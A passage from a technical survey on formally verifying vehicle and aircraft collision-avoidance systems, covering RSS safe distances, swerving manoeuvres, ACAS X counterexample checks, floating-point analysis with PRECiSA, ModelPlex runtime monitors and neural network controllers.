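Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. Everything before the minus sign is the robot's braking condition with ρ in place of ε. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as it can. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 79 m behind.

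The rule avoids the mistake in d_rest because it assumes that the rear car brakes no harder than the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies RSS in KeYmaera X for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on. It also shows that the distances are no larger than necessary, since if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. They are minimal only for those worst-case limits, and most real encounters would need less distance.

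Responsibility is harder to formalise than safe distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS rules for logicians, proves that a car making the prescribed response avoids a collision. It argues only informally that the car also meets the RSS principles of responsibility, because those principles have no formal definition. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) attempts to supply part of that definition using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving and permits it to drive assertively. Writing both rules as formulas makes it possible to check whether they contradict each other.

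Each new traffic situation also needs its own rule. Ichiro Hasuo's group developed a goal-aware version of RSS, which plans a sequence of manoeuvres that must both avoid collisions and reach a goal, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) extends the program logic of goal-aware RSS to intersections. Its algorithm takes a graph of the possible manoeuvres and automatically finds a condition under which they are safe. In experiments, the condition was not overly conservative.

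These results assume that all vehicles follow the rules. If they do, RSS guarantees no collisions, but the guarantee no longer holds if even one driver breaks the rules. Passive safety assumes only that obstacles have a top speed, but it allows them to hit a stopped robot.

### Braking while swerving

At high speed a car can often steer around an obstacle that it could not stop for. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, in *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, add swerving into the next lane to RSS as a permitted response and show that it allows cars to follow more closely. Suppose the coefficient of friction μ between tyres and road is 0.7, and the car must move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle:

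| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 11.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 65.6 m | 22.8 m |

A driver may want to do both, but the tyres have a limited grip to share between them. Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin (2020), in *Formal Verification of Braking while Swerving in Automobiles*, describe the trade-off with an angle φ:

```
braking:   c1 = μg·cos φ          turning:   c2 = μg·sin φ          c1² + c2² = (μg)²
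```

At φ = 0 the car only brakes, and at φ = 90° it only turns. At 70° it has 94% of the full turning force and still 34% of the full braking force. As it slows down, the same sideways force turns it more sharply, so its path is a logarithmic spiral around the point where it will stop. Its distance from that point is:

```
r = r0·e^(−2(c1/c2)θ)         r0 = v0² / √(c2² + 4·c1²)
```

Here θ is the angle the car has turned through, and v0 is its initial speed. An obstacle is safe if it lies outside the spiral. KeYmaera X could not express exponentials directly, so the team gave e^(−(c1/c2)θ) its own variable and differential equation, much as other proofs do for sines and cosines.

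| | Turning only | Braking while turning |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Circular arc, then straight | Spiral until the car stops |
| Shape of the car | Rectangle with no body behind the rear axle | Point |
| No collision if the obstacle starts in the implicit safe region | Proved in KeYmaera X | Proved in KeYmaera X |
| Implicit and explicit regions are equivalent | Proved in KeYmaera X | Proved in KeYmaera X in polar coordinates, by hand in x and y |

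The turning-only theorem is closer to a usable rule. When a real vehicle turns, its rear end swings outwards, by only a few centimetres for an ordinary car but by more for a bus. The team's companion paper, *Formal Verification of Swerving Maneuvers for Car Collision Avoidance*, deals with a realistic body shape.

In the combined manoeuvre, by contrast, an obstacle one centimetre outside the spiral counts as safe, although any real car is wide enough to hit it. With μ = 0.7, φ = 70° and an initial speed of 15 m/s, the car stops 23 m to the side of its original line, which would take it off most roads. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that following the spiral to the end is unrealistic. Both models assume one stationary obstacle, no skidding and a known, constant coefficient of friction.

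### Highway driving and Autoware

KeYmaera proofs about cars go back to at least 2011. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs about highway lane control, intersections and variable speed limits. More recent work starts from other people's driving software or simulators.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) took up a public challenge to verify a car driven by a neural network on a highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They model two cars in one lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time within its limits, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary from moment to moment. They prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip. When the controlled car is behind, the margin for its reaction time is again (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv), where a is its chosen acceleration.

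When the controlled car is in front, it has to accelerate to avoid a collision, and stopping is the worst thing it could do. Suppose the speed limit is 40 m/s, the car behind is already at that speed, and the controlled car is at 30 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s². The car behind gets 25 m closer before their speeds match, so the initial gap must be more than 25 m.

Each theorem involves only one other car. If the car ahead brakes and the driver behind is careless, the controlled car would have to brake to avoid one and accelerate to avoid the other, so it may have no safe choice. An advisory system can often send an aircraft above or below a conflict, but a car in a single lane has only the space between the cars ahead and behind. Under RSS, the driver behind would be at fault, but the crash could still happen.

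The project also found that the challenge's simulator contradicted its written specification. Under the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with a real brake command, but verification showed that the network was still unsafe. It caused 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment, including one that braking could have avoided.

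Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, works with Autoware, an open-source driving system that people use on real roads. The controller receives a planned path as a series of waypoints and chooses steering and acceleration. Ishii models it with the position (x, y) of the next waypoint as seen from the car, where x points ahead and y to the left:

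```
x′ = v(ky − 1),     y′ = −vkx,     v′ = a
```

The car's control inputs are the curvature k and the acceleration a. Because the coordinates move with the car, the model needs no sines or cosines. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that the car can reach the waypoint and that its position and speed stay within set tolerances of the plan. Monitors then checked the model's assumptions against simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. The Autoware driving software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target positions and about 0.8 m/s of its target speeds.

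The theorem covers only path following and includes no other road users, so it shows that the car keeps to its plan but not that the plan avoids collisions. A separate proof about the plan would have to allow for the car's errors in speed and position. For a car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, an extra 0.8 m/s adds 1.7 m to the braking distance, four times the largest position error.

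## Checking a real avoidance system against the proved regions

A theorem about a safe region covers any system whose advice stays within that region. Jeannin and colleagues checked whether ACAS X meets this condition by comparing its advice with their formulas, state by state. Kouskoulas and colleagues later did the same with their Coq predicate, for encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X. Both groups found states where the system's advice failed the check although other advice would have passed.

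### Querying the table instead of modelling it

A direct proof about ACAS X is impractical, partly because its score table takes up more than 500 megabytes when uncompressed. Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore treat the system's logic as opaque. They give it a state, record the advisory that comes back, and test that advisory against the proved condition:

```
for each stored state s:
    a  =  the advisory that ACAS X gives in s
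    if a passes the proved condition in s:               no objection
    else if another available advisory passes in s:      counterexample
    else:                                                unresolvable
```

The condition already accounts for every later motion the model allows, so each test needs only arithmetic and no simulation. When the developers revise the table, they only have to rerun the comparison, because the proofs don't depend on the table.

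The system's advisory counts as a counterexample only if a better one was available, because sometimes no advisory can help. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude, one second apart, every advisory fails.

*Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* gives a counterexample. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s). An intruder 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher is descending at the same rate, and the aircraft are closing at 180 ft/s. ACAS X advises "do not climb", and the pilot levels off immediately at g/4.

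```
horizontal overlap begins:           (4,000 − 500) / 180     =  19.4 s
intruder's altitude by then:         1,200 − 50 × 19.4       =  about 230 ft
ownship's altitude if it climbs on:  50 × 19.4               =  about 970 ft
ownship's altitude if it levels off: 50² / (2 × 8.04)        =  about 155 ft
```

With no advisory, the ownship would have been about 740 ft above the intruder. Obeying the advisory puts it about 75 ft below, which is an NMAC. A "Maintain climb" advisory would have passed the test.

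A counterexample doesn't prove that an NMAC would happen. ACAS X might correct its advice a few seconds later, and the proved conditions also reject some safe states.

### 648 billion stored states

The ACAS X tables hold scores for selected values of seven quantities:

| Quantity | Stored values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Ownship's vertical speed | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
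| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | |
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Direction of relative motion | 37 | 0° to 180° |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 648,591,384,375 states. Jeannin and colleagues had first checked run 12, the July 2014 version, on 4,461,600 head-on states and found 32,782 counterexamples and 11,524 unresolvable states.

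Jeannin and colleagues checked every stored state of the next version, run 13, in about 8 days on 10 machines with 48 cores each. With the explicit formulas, each core checked at least 1,900 states a second on average.

The check used 16 settings for the pilot's delay and acceleration. It applied both the safe test, which assumes the pilot follows the first advisory forever, and the safeable test, which allows a later correction.

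| | Safe test | Safeable test |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | About 196 billion, all with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory | About 648 billion |
| Counterexamples per setting | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| Unresolvable states per setting | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The safe counterexamples make up nearly 8% of the states checked. An earlier report on run 13 gave 2.3% to 2.4% because it divided a similar count by all 648 billion states rather than by the states checked. Neither figure is the chance of receiving bad advice in flight, because many combinations of values rarely occur and the designers placed stored states closer together where the danger is greater. For example, the stored altitude differences are 50 ft apart near zero and 4,000 ft apart at the extremes.

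When the team ran safe counterexamples through the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them by issuing further advisories. The safeable counterexamples are much fewer but more worrying, because in those states further advisories may come too late.

The comparison also simplifies how ACAS X works in the air. It assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly, whereas the real system relies on imperfect sensors. It leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes to its scores during flight, for example near the ground or when coordinating with another equipped aircraft. The advisory a pilot receives may therefore differ from the one in the comparison.

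### Why a slower pilot can mean fewer counterexamples

In each setting, the pilot begins to follow the first advisory after δ seconds and a second one after ε seconds. Until the pilot complies, the aircraft may accelerate up or down at any rate up to ad. The numbers of safeable counterexamples, in millions, were:

| Limit ad | δ = 0, ε = 1 s | δ = 1, ε = 2 s | δ = 3, ε = 5 s | δ = 5, ε = 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
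| Almost 0 | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
| g/6 | 310 | 117 | 101 | 165 |
| g/3 | 353 | 139 | 278 | 545 |
| g/2 | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

In the top row, the number of counterexamples falls as the pilot gets slower, although the table's advice stays the same. Fewer alternatives pass when the pilot is slower, so some states change from counterexamples to unresolvable. Unresolvable states in that row rise from 11.0 to 11.6 billion.

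The safe test shows the same effect in a simpler calculation. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 7 s from horizontal overlap, and the system advises "do not descend". This fails because it permits level flight. The alternative is to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which passes only if the ownship gains more than 100 ft in time:

```
pilot reacts at once:         25 × 7 − 39  =  136 ft     counterexample
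pilot stays level for 3 s:    25 × 4 − 39  =   61 ft     unresolvable
```

A descent gives the same results in the other direction.

In the lower rows, the pilot's freedom to accelerate the wrong way during the delay matters more. At g/2, the count is more than five times as high with a 5 s delay as with a 1 s delay. Jeannin and colleagues write that the count tends to fall with longer delays, but in their figures it falls steadily only when ad is almost zero. Judging whether one version of the system is safer than another therefore requires comparing the number of unresolvable states as well as the count.

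Unresolvable states outnumber safeable counterexamples by more than 15 to 1 in every setting. In some unresolvable states, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is unavoidable, while others fail only because the proved condition is too strict. The comparison examines each state separately, so it doesn't show whether earlier advice from ACAS X could have led the aircraft to that state.

### Advice that later advice cannot repair

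In one safeable counterexample, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and an intruder 300 ft above it is descending at 3,000 ft/min. They are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing at only 90 ft/s, and the intruder will pass slightly to one side. The horizontal overlap lasts from 12.6 s to 19.6 s. ACAS X advises the ownship to maintain its descent. The pilot responds after 5 s and can follow a new advisory after 7 s.

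With an acceleration of g/4 for the first advisory and g/3 for the second, the possible outcomes are:

| First advisory | Second advisory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain descent | Descend at 2,500 ft/min | Intruder only 75 ft above at the end of the overlap: NMAC |
| Maintain descent | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | Ownship only 78 ft above at the start of the overlap: NMAC |
| Do not descend | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | Ownship 184 ft above at the start, and the gap is growing: no NMAC |

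The strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, but the intruder is descending faster and keeps gaining on the ownship. The overlap lasts seven seconds, long enough for the intruder to get too close. If it lasted only a second or two, the aircraft would separate horizontally first. A climb would work if the pilot stopped descending two seconds earlier, as "do not descend" requires.

### When both aircraft carry ACAS X

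In the 2017 study, Kouskoulas and colleagues examined a prototype of ACAS X as part of the team's evaluation of run 15, the final version. They queried the system for its advisories to both aircraft at each selected state, then tested the two advisories together. They assumed straight horizontal flight, with pilots responding to the first advisory after 5 s and to later ones after 3 s. They counted a state as a counterexample if the system's pair of advisories failed but some other pair passed.

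| Stage | Number of states |
|---|---|
| States examined | 589,560 |
| Safeable counterexamples | 29,295 |
| Advice led to an NMAC in a full simulation | 3,301 |

The last row is stronger evidence than a failed test alone, because the complete system could correct its advice during the simulation. But the team examined only about one in 47 million of the system's state points, which it counts at more than 28 trillion, so the 5% share of counterexamples may not hold elsewhere.

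All 3,301 states had a horizontal closing speed of between 10 and 200 ft/s. Since the puck is 1,000 ft across, the closing speed determines how long a direct encounter can last:

| Closing speed | Longest horizontal conflict |
|---|---|
| 800 ft/s | 1.25 s |
| 200 ft/s | 5 s |
| 100 ft/s | 10 s |
| 10 ft/s | 100 s |

In the encounter the team published, two aircraft fly almost parallel paths that cross at a very small angle. The intruder descends from above at 8,500 ft/min, while the ownship descends at 2,500 ft/min. ACAS X tells the ownship not to descend and the intruder to maintain its vertical speed, which takes the intruder down through the ownship's altitude. At high closing speed, the horizontal conflict would be brief, and the intruder could easily cross that altitude before or after it. Here the aircraft are still within 500 ft of each other horizontally, and a near mid-air collision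 (NMAC) occurs at 12 s. Their vertical separation falls to 15.5 ft.

The opposite advice would have been safe. If ACAS X had advised the ownship to maintain its descent and the intruder not to descend, the intruder would have stayed above the ownship.

Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the designers had made a mistaken assumption about how long aircraft can remain close horizontally. The vertical score table includes the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, but has no separate input for how long the loss will last. The same information is missing from VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, which Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues studied in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). Because VerticalCAS doesn't receive the closing speed, their safe regions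 assume that a horizontal conflict might never end.

### What the developers changed

The "do not climb" encounter at 180 ft/s is the clearest case where the comparison prompted a change. Inspection of the table showed that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause. According to *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system*, the developers were improving the timing components as a result. In 2017, they were also working on the problem of slow closing speeds for the final system.

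Simulation had already revealed some of the same problems. For another encounter in which "do not climb" causes an NMAC, Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers had found the behaviour independently and planned to correct it. But Kouskoulas and colleagues say that the comparisons found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that standard simulation and testing had missed. That figure counts states, and one fault in the table can affect many states, so we can't infer the number of separate faults from it.

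The team also turned counterexamples into short test encounters and gave them to the developers for stress testing. None of these studies reports a repeat comparison after the corrections. ACAS Xa also continued to develop, and Katz and colleagues cite a 2022 EUROCONTROL validation report on a proposed change to it. The results for runs 13 and 15 may therefore not apply to the equipment now approved for service.

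In 2015, the team and the developers were discussing ways to build the proved regions into the system itself:

- add a very large penalty for advice outside the regions when computing the table
- check the chosen advisory in flight and replace it if it fails
- use the regions to adjust the scores in flight, as ACAS X already does for proximity to the ground.

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) later applied a related idea to neural networks by building the safeable condition into a network's structure. In the paper's experiments, the network gave no unsafeable advice and was about 95% to 97% accurate.

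### Between the stored states

Real aircraft almost never fly in exactly one of the stored states. ACAS X calculates scores for the states in between by multilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points. This can produce an advisory that none of those points has. A simple example with two stored states, A and B, shows how:

| Advisory | Score at A | Score halfway | Score at B |
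|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| Descend | −10 | −6 | −2 |
| No advisory | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The system advises a climb at stored state A and a descent at stored state B, but gives no advisory halfway between them. The comparison tests only the stored states, so if both pass, it finds no problem, even if the lack of an advisory at the midpoint would be dangerous. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their run 13 comparison a thorough test of the tables, not a verification.

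The proved regions apply to every real-valued state, but there is no proof of which advisory ACAS X gives throughout each cell between grid points. If all corners of a cell have the same advisory, so does its interior, and the team considered it enough to check the corners. For other cells, the 2015 proposal was to look for any advisory that is unsafe somewhere in the cell and has the best score somewhere in the cell. Those may be different points, so finding such an advisory does not prove the cell unsafe, and the analyst would divide the cell into smaller ones and check again. If no advisory meets both conditions, the whole cell is safe.

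Later researchers have checked continuous ranges of states for neural networks that imitate such tables. Julian and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries of the safeable regions with straight lines so that the Reluplex solver could search for bad advice anywhere within a region. Of 42,032 searches, 3,957 found a counterexample. In about two thirds of these, the network's output was "clear of conflict". The solver returns only one example per search, so the figure of 3,957 is not comparable with the counts for run 13.

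Many of the counterexamples came from a requirement that is almost impossible to meet. In some places, the region where a climb is unsafeable and the region where a descent is unsafeable meet at a single point, and no other advisory works nearby. To pass, the network must switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues proposed limiting the check to states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave some room for the switch.

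In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoided the straight-line approximation in their final result. They used Jeannin and colleagues' theorem to derive a condition on a network's inputs and outputs, then checked it for every real-valued input within set ranges. For intruders in level flight, they examined eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict".

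| Previous advisory | Result for level intruders |
|---|---|
| "Do not climb" or "do not descend" | Both networks proved safe |
| Any of the six climb or descend advisories | All six networks unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples each |

In one unsafe case, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min, then to descend at 1,500 ft/min, and the reversal caused a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The check leaves out "clear of conflict" advice. When Teuber and colleagues tried climbing or descending intruders, even the two networks proved safe for level intruders had counterexamples.

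These proofs and counterexamples apply only to the networks, which are simplified, open-source stand-ins for ACAS X. Researchers still use such stand-ins as test cases, most recently in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Checking the real system in the same way would require its actual tables, its interpolation method, and the adjustments it makes in flight.

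## Carrying the guarantee into running software

The theorems described so far concern exact real numbers and idealised programs. A real vehicle runs code that rounds numbers, may contain mistakes and controls a machine that the model describes only approximately. Researchers have closed parts of this gap in several ways.

| Method | Evidence that the running software is safe | Main gap left |
|---|---|---|
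| Tests against the formal definitions | Code and definitions agree on many test cases | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Floating-point analysis | A proof covers every rounded comparison | The compiler, and the response to a warning |
| Runtime monitor | Every command must satisfy a proved formula | What happens once the model is wrong |
| Controller built from proved tests | A proved calculation selects the manoeuvre | The code around that calculation |
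| Network verification | A solver checks all inputs in a range | Inputs outside the range, and rounding |

### Testing code against its formal definition

NASA's process for developing DAIDALUS and related software is called MINERVA, short for "Mirrored Implementation Numerically Evaluated against Rigorously Verified Algorithms". Developers write an algorithm in PVS and prove it correct. They translate it into Java, C++ or Python, giving each function the same inputs and outputs as its PVS original. Then they run both versions on the same test cases and compare the answers.

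Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018), in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, report what these comparisons found in PolyCARP, a library that helps drones stay inside or outside polygonal areas. The team generated 500 polygons and tested 200 points for each, many of them on or near a corner or an edge. The tests exposed four bugs in the hand-translated code:

| Task | Mistake | Effect in the tests |
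|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest edge (Java) | The loop skipped the last edge | It suggested a recovery point 700 m away instead of 2 m |
| Find an extreme corner (C++) | The loop skipped the last corner | It rejected valid polygons |
| Suggest a recovery point (C++) | It returned a rejected candidate instead of the original position | It suggested a point 9 km away |
| Choose a direction at a corner (Java and C++) | One vector appeared twice in a product | A condition was always true, so a valid recovery point was missed |

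These are ordinary translation mistakes, and a proof about the PVS version can't reveal them. The third appeared only because the tests included badly formed polygons, which the algorithm is not meant to receive. After the corrections, the two versions agreed on every test in a run of almost 19 hours.

Narkawicz and colleagues say this agreement gives confidence but not an absolute guarantee. Thousands of successful tests can still miss a rare error, as they did with the prevention bands.

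### How rounding changes a decision

Most programs store numbers to about 16 significant digits. An error in the last digit hardly affects a distance, but it can change which branch of a program runs. The formula for τmod, for example, depends on whether s·v is negative, which means that the aircraft are getting closer. Suppose s = (−3, 1) nmi and v = (0.1, 0.3) nmi per minute:

```
exact:      −3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3  =  −0.3 + 0.3                   =   0
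computed:   −3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3  =  −0.30000000000000004 + 0.3   ≈  −5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷
```

The aircraft are at their closest approach, so τmod should be −1. Because of rounding, the program instead calculates that they are still approaching, divides by a tiny number and gets a τmod of more than 300 billion years. This error is harmless because neither value lies between 0 and 35 s. But if rounding changed the result of comparing an altitude difference with 450 ft, the program could give the wrong answer about whether the aircraft are well clear.

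PRECiSA, a NASA program, reads a definition in PVS and generates C code that detects such cases. It calculates an upper bound ε on the rounding error in each comparison. In simplified form, the generated code for τmod is:

```
g = sx·vx + sy·vy        (computed with rounding)

if g < −ε:      use the formula for approaching aircraft
if g ≥ ε:       return −1
otherwise:      return a warning
```

If g is below −ε, the exact value must be negative, and if g is ε or more, the exact value can't be negative. In the example, any valid ε is at least 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the code returns a warning.

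The bound depends on the range of the inputs. For components between 1 and 2, PRECiSA computes ε = 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁵ and generates a proof of this bound that PVS can check. Similar reasoning gives a bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ ft²/s for components of up to 20,000 ft and 800 ft/s, so warnings from this comparison should be rare. Some will be unnecessary, because the function returns a warning even when the relative velocity, and therefore g, is exactly zero.

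In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues applied the method to the part of DAIDALUS that predicts whether two aircraft will stop being well clear. The full definition was too complex for PRECiSA, so they split it into six cases, according to whether the relative vertical motion is upwards, downwards or zero and whether the aircraft are moving horizontally relative to each other. They proved in PVS that the six cases together are equivalent to the original definition.

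For each case, PRECiSA generated one function that confirms a violation and another that confirms its absence. If neither gives a definite answer, the program returns a warning. Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, then produced the statements that had to be true for the code to be correct, and the team proved them in PVS. If the inputs lie in the ranges used to calculate the bounds, any answer other than a warning matches the exact definition. The proofs also rule out overflow, which occurs when a number is too large to store.

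This result covers the well-clear prediction but not the bands of recommended manoeuvres or the compiler that turns C into machine code. It accounts for rounding but not for inaccurate sensors. The system that calls the program must also handle warnings safely, for instance by treating each one as a possible violation. DAIDALUS's own Java and C++ code is still linked to the proofs only by testing.

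### Monitors derived from a proved model

A runtime monitor checks a controller's decisions while the vehicle operates, so the controller does not need its own proof. ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, derives the monitor's formula from a proved model.

Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a toy car at position p. The controller sets the car's velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds, and must keep p above zero. The proved model permits any velocity for which p + Tv > 0. ModelPlex turns this into a condition on the values before a decision and the values after it, which carry a plus sign:

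```
p⁺ = p     and     p + T·v⁺ > 0     and     t⁺ = 0
```

At each decision, the controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that is safe until the next decision, and restart the clock t. With p = 10 m and T = 0.5 s, it may choose −15 m/s, which leaves the car at 2.5 m or more, but not −25 m/s. The monitor only has to do arithmetic. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018) explains that the computationally demanding reasoning about differential equations is done beforehand in the proof.

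The monitor sits between the controller and the motor or brakes. If a command fails the test, the monitor replaces it with a fallback action that the proof has shown to be safe. In the toy example, the fallback could be to stop.

ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which checks whether successive sensor readings fit the model's equations of motion. If the toy car starts at 10 m and drives at −10 m/s for half a second, it should be at 5 m. Suppose the sensor reads 4 m instead. The command was acceptable, but something else is wrong. The car may be on a slope, or the sensor may be faulty.

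This second check matters because a proof applies only to systems that behave like its model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of taking a proved model of a bouncing ball and renaming it "car", which makes no real car safer. A model monitor would expose the mistake as soon as the car moved in a way that the ball could not.

Detecting that a model is wrong doesn't correct it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a fallback can recover from a violation if the faulty action has had no permanent physical effect. A monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motor, but it can't undo movement the car has already made. One way to handle a wrong model is to prepare for several possible ones. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes changing the equations,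 controller and safety proof together, so that the updated model also has a proof.

Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing a controller monitor on their neural highway controller. VeriPhy replaces any rejected action with the fallback. Justified Speculative Control takes the network's highest-rated action among those that pass. The team ran 1,000 simulated drives in which the car ahead braked hard. Every drive started from a state where the controlled car could still avoid a crash.

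| Controller | Drives ending in a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with VeriPhy | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with Justified Speculative Control | 0% | 16.47 |

The full version of VeriPhy also generates code whose machine arithmetic is proved correct, but the team used a Python version without that guarantee. Justified Speculative Control normally checks actions only while the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched off the protection in most states, so the team checked only whether each state was inside the proved region. The theorem doesn't cover motion that didn't fit the model, so the absence of crashes in those cases is experimental evidence.

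NASA's ICAROUS software for small drones also surrounds an unproved component with proved ones. In *ICAROUS*, Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues describe a proved detector that identifies a danger and a proved resolver that calculates ranges of safe manoeuvres. An optimiser, which may be too complex to verify, picks a manoeuvre that suits the mission, and a proved check decides whether to accept it. If the optimiser finds none, the drone can still use one from the resolver. The proofs cover the algorithms, and tests link the algorithms to the code, as in MINERVA.

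### Controllers built from proved tests

A monitor needs a fallback that will work when it intervenes. Kouskoulas and colleagues' 2019 method uses the proved vertical test to choose both when to intervene and which manoeuvre to make. Its controller divides states into four regions.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the only available plan is to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The pilot stays level for up to 5 s, then accelerates upwards at g/4 to g/2. The controller makes a decision every second.

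| Region | Meaning | What the controller does | Time until horizontal overlap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeable | A safe plan will still be available at the next decision | Leaves the main system alone | More than 11.6 s |
| Critical | A safe plan exists, but waiting could make it too late | Starts a safe plan now | 10.6 to 11.6 s |
| Unsafe | No plan guarantees separation, though the aircraft may still avoid an NMAC | Chooses the plan with the greatest guaranteed separation | 3.5 to 10.6 s |
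| Fail | An NMAC is unavoidable or already happening | Same as for unsafe states | Less than 3.5 s |

The controller intervenes at the last moment when it can still guarantee safety. Until then, the main system can serve other aims, such as reducing alerts. As long as the aircraft behave as modelled, a state can't pass from safeable to unsafe without a decision in the critical region.

The team used Coq to generate a program from the calculation of minimum vertical separation it had proved correct. Additional code around this program handles events that the model rules out. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, so an implementation that rounds them needs an analysis like PRECiSA's.

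Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the safety controller with Run 14 of ACAS X, the current version in May 2016. They chose critical states in which ACAS X gave advice that could lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) although safe advice existed. When sensor errors stayed within the limits assumed in the proof, the controller prevented every NMAC.

They then added the noise of the actual tracking system while the controller still assumed perfect measurements. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance fell from 600 ft to 500 ft within seconds, but the tracker showed it rising from 50 ft to 800 ft. Across 12,109 difficult encounters, ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in about 90%. Adding the safety controller's preferences to its scores reduced this to about 45%, and the safety controller alone did better still. In response, the developers improved the tracker in later versions.

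In 500,000 encounters representing ordinary US air traffic, the benefit was much smaller:

| System | Probability of an NMAC in an encounter |
|---|---|
| TCAS | 0.0278% |
| ACAS X | 0.0169% |
| ACAS X with the safety controller | 0.0163% |

The last two figures differ by less than twice the combined standard deviation, so they are weak evidence of an improvement in ordinary traffic. They suggest that the extra controller caused no overall harm. The states it was designed for are too rare to affect the average much.

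The Johns Hopkins group later applied the idea to ground vehicles. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues placed a similar controller behind the path planner of a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The controller significantly reduced the number of collisions in difficult simulations with pedestrians and other vehicles.

### Coq controllers on a quadcopter

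In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) used Coq to verify two small programs, one that limits a quadcopter's velocity and another that limits its altitude. They ran both on a real quadcopter.

The limiters are sampled-data controllers, which read the sensors at intervals while the quadcopter moves continuously. A limiter's test must therefore allow for the distance the quadcopter covers before the next reading, as the robot's braking condition does.

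UCSD (September 2015) published a video of an altitude limiter test. With the throttle fully open, the pilot flew aggressively near the height limit, and the limiter repeatedly engaged and kept the quadcopter within bounds. *Modular Deductive Verification of Sampled-Data Systems*, by Ricketts, Malecha and Lerner, presents rules for verifying such controllers part by part, which makes larger systems manageable.

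The group's framework, VeriDrone, aims to keep the whole argument inside Coq. Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues write in *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems* that it supports reasoning about everything from high-level models to the C code that implements them. *A New Hierarchical Software Architecture Towards Safety-Critical Aspects of a Drone System* (2019) cites the group's work for the point that subtle floating-point problems could make a drone crash.

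### A proved region as the specification for a neural network

A neural network consists of thousands of learned numbers and contains no written rule that can be compared with a theorem. But a proved safe region specifies which outputs are acceptable in each state, regardless of how they were calculated.

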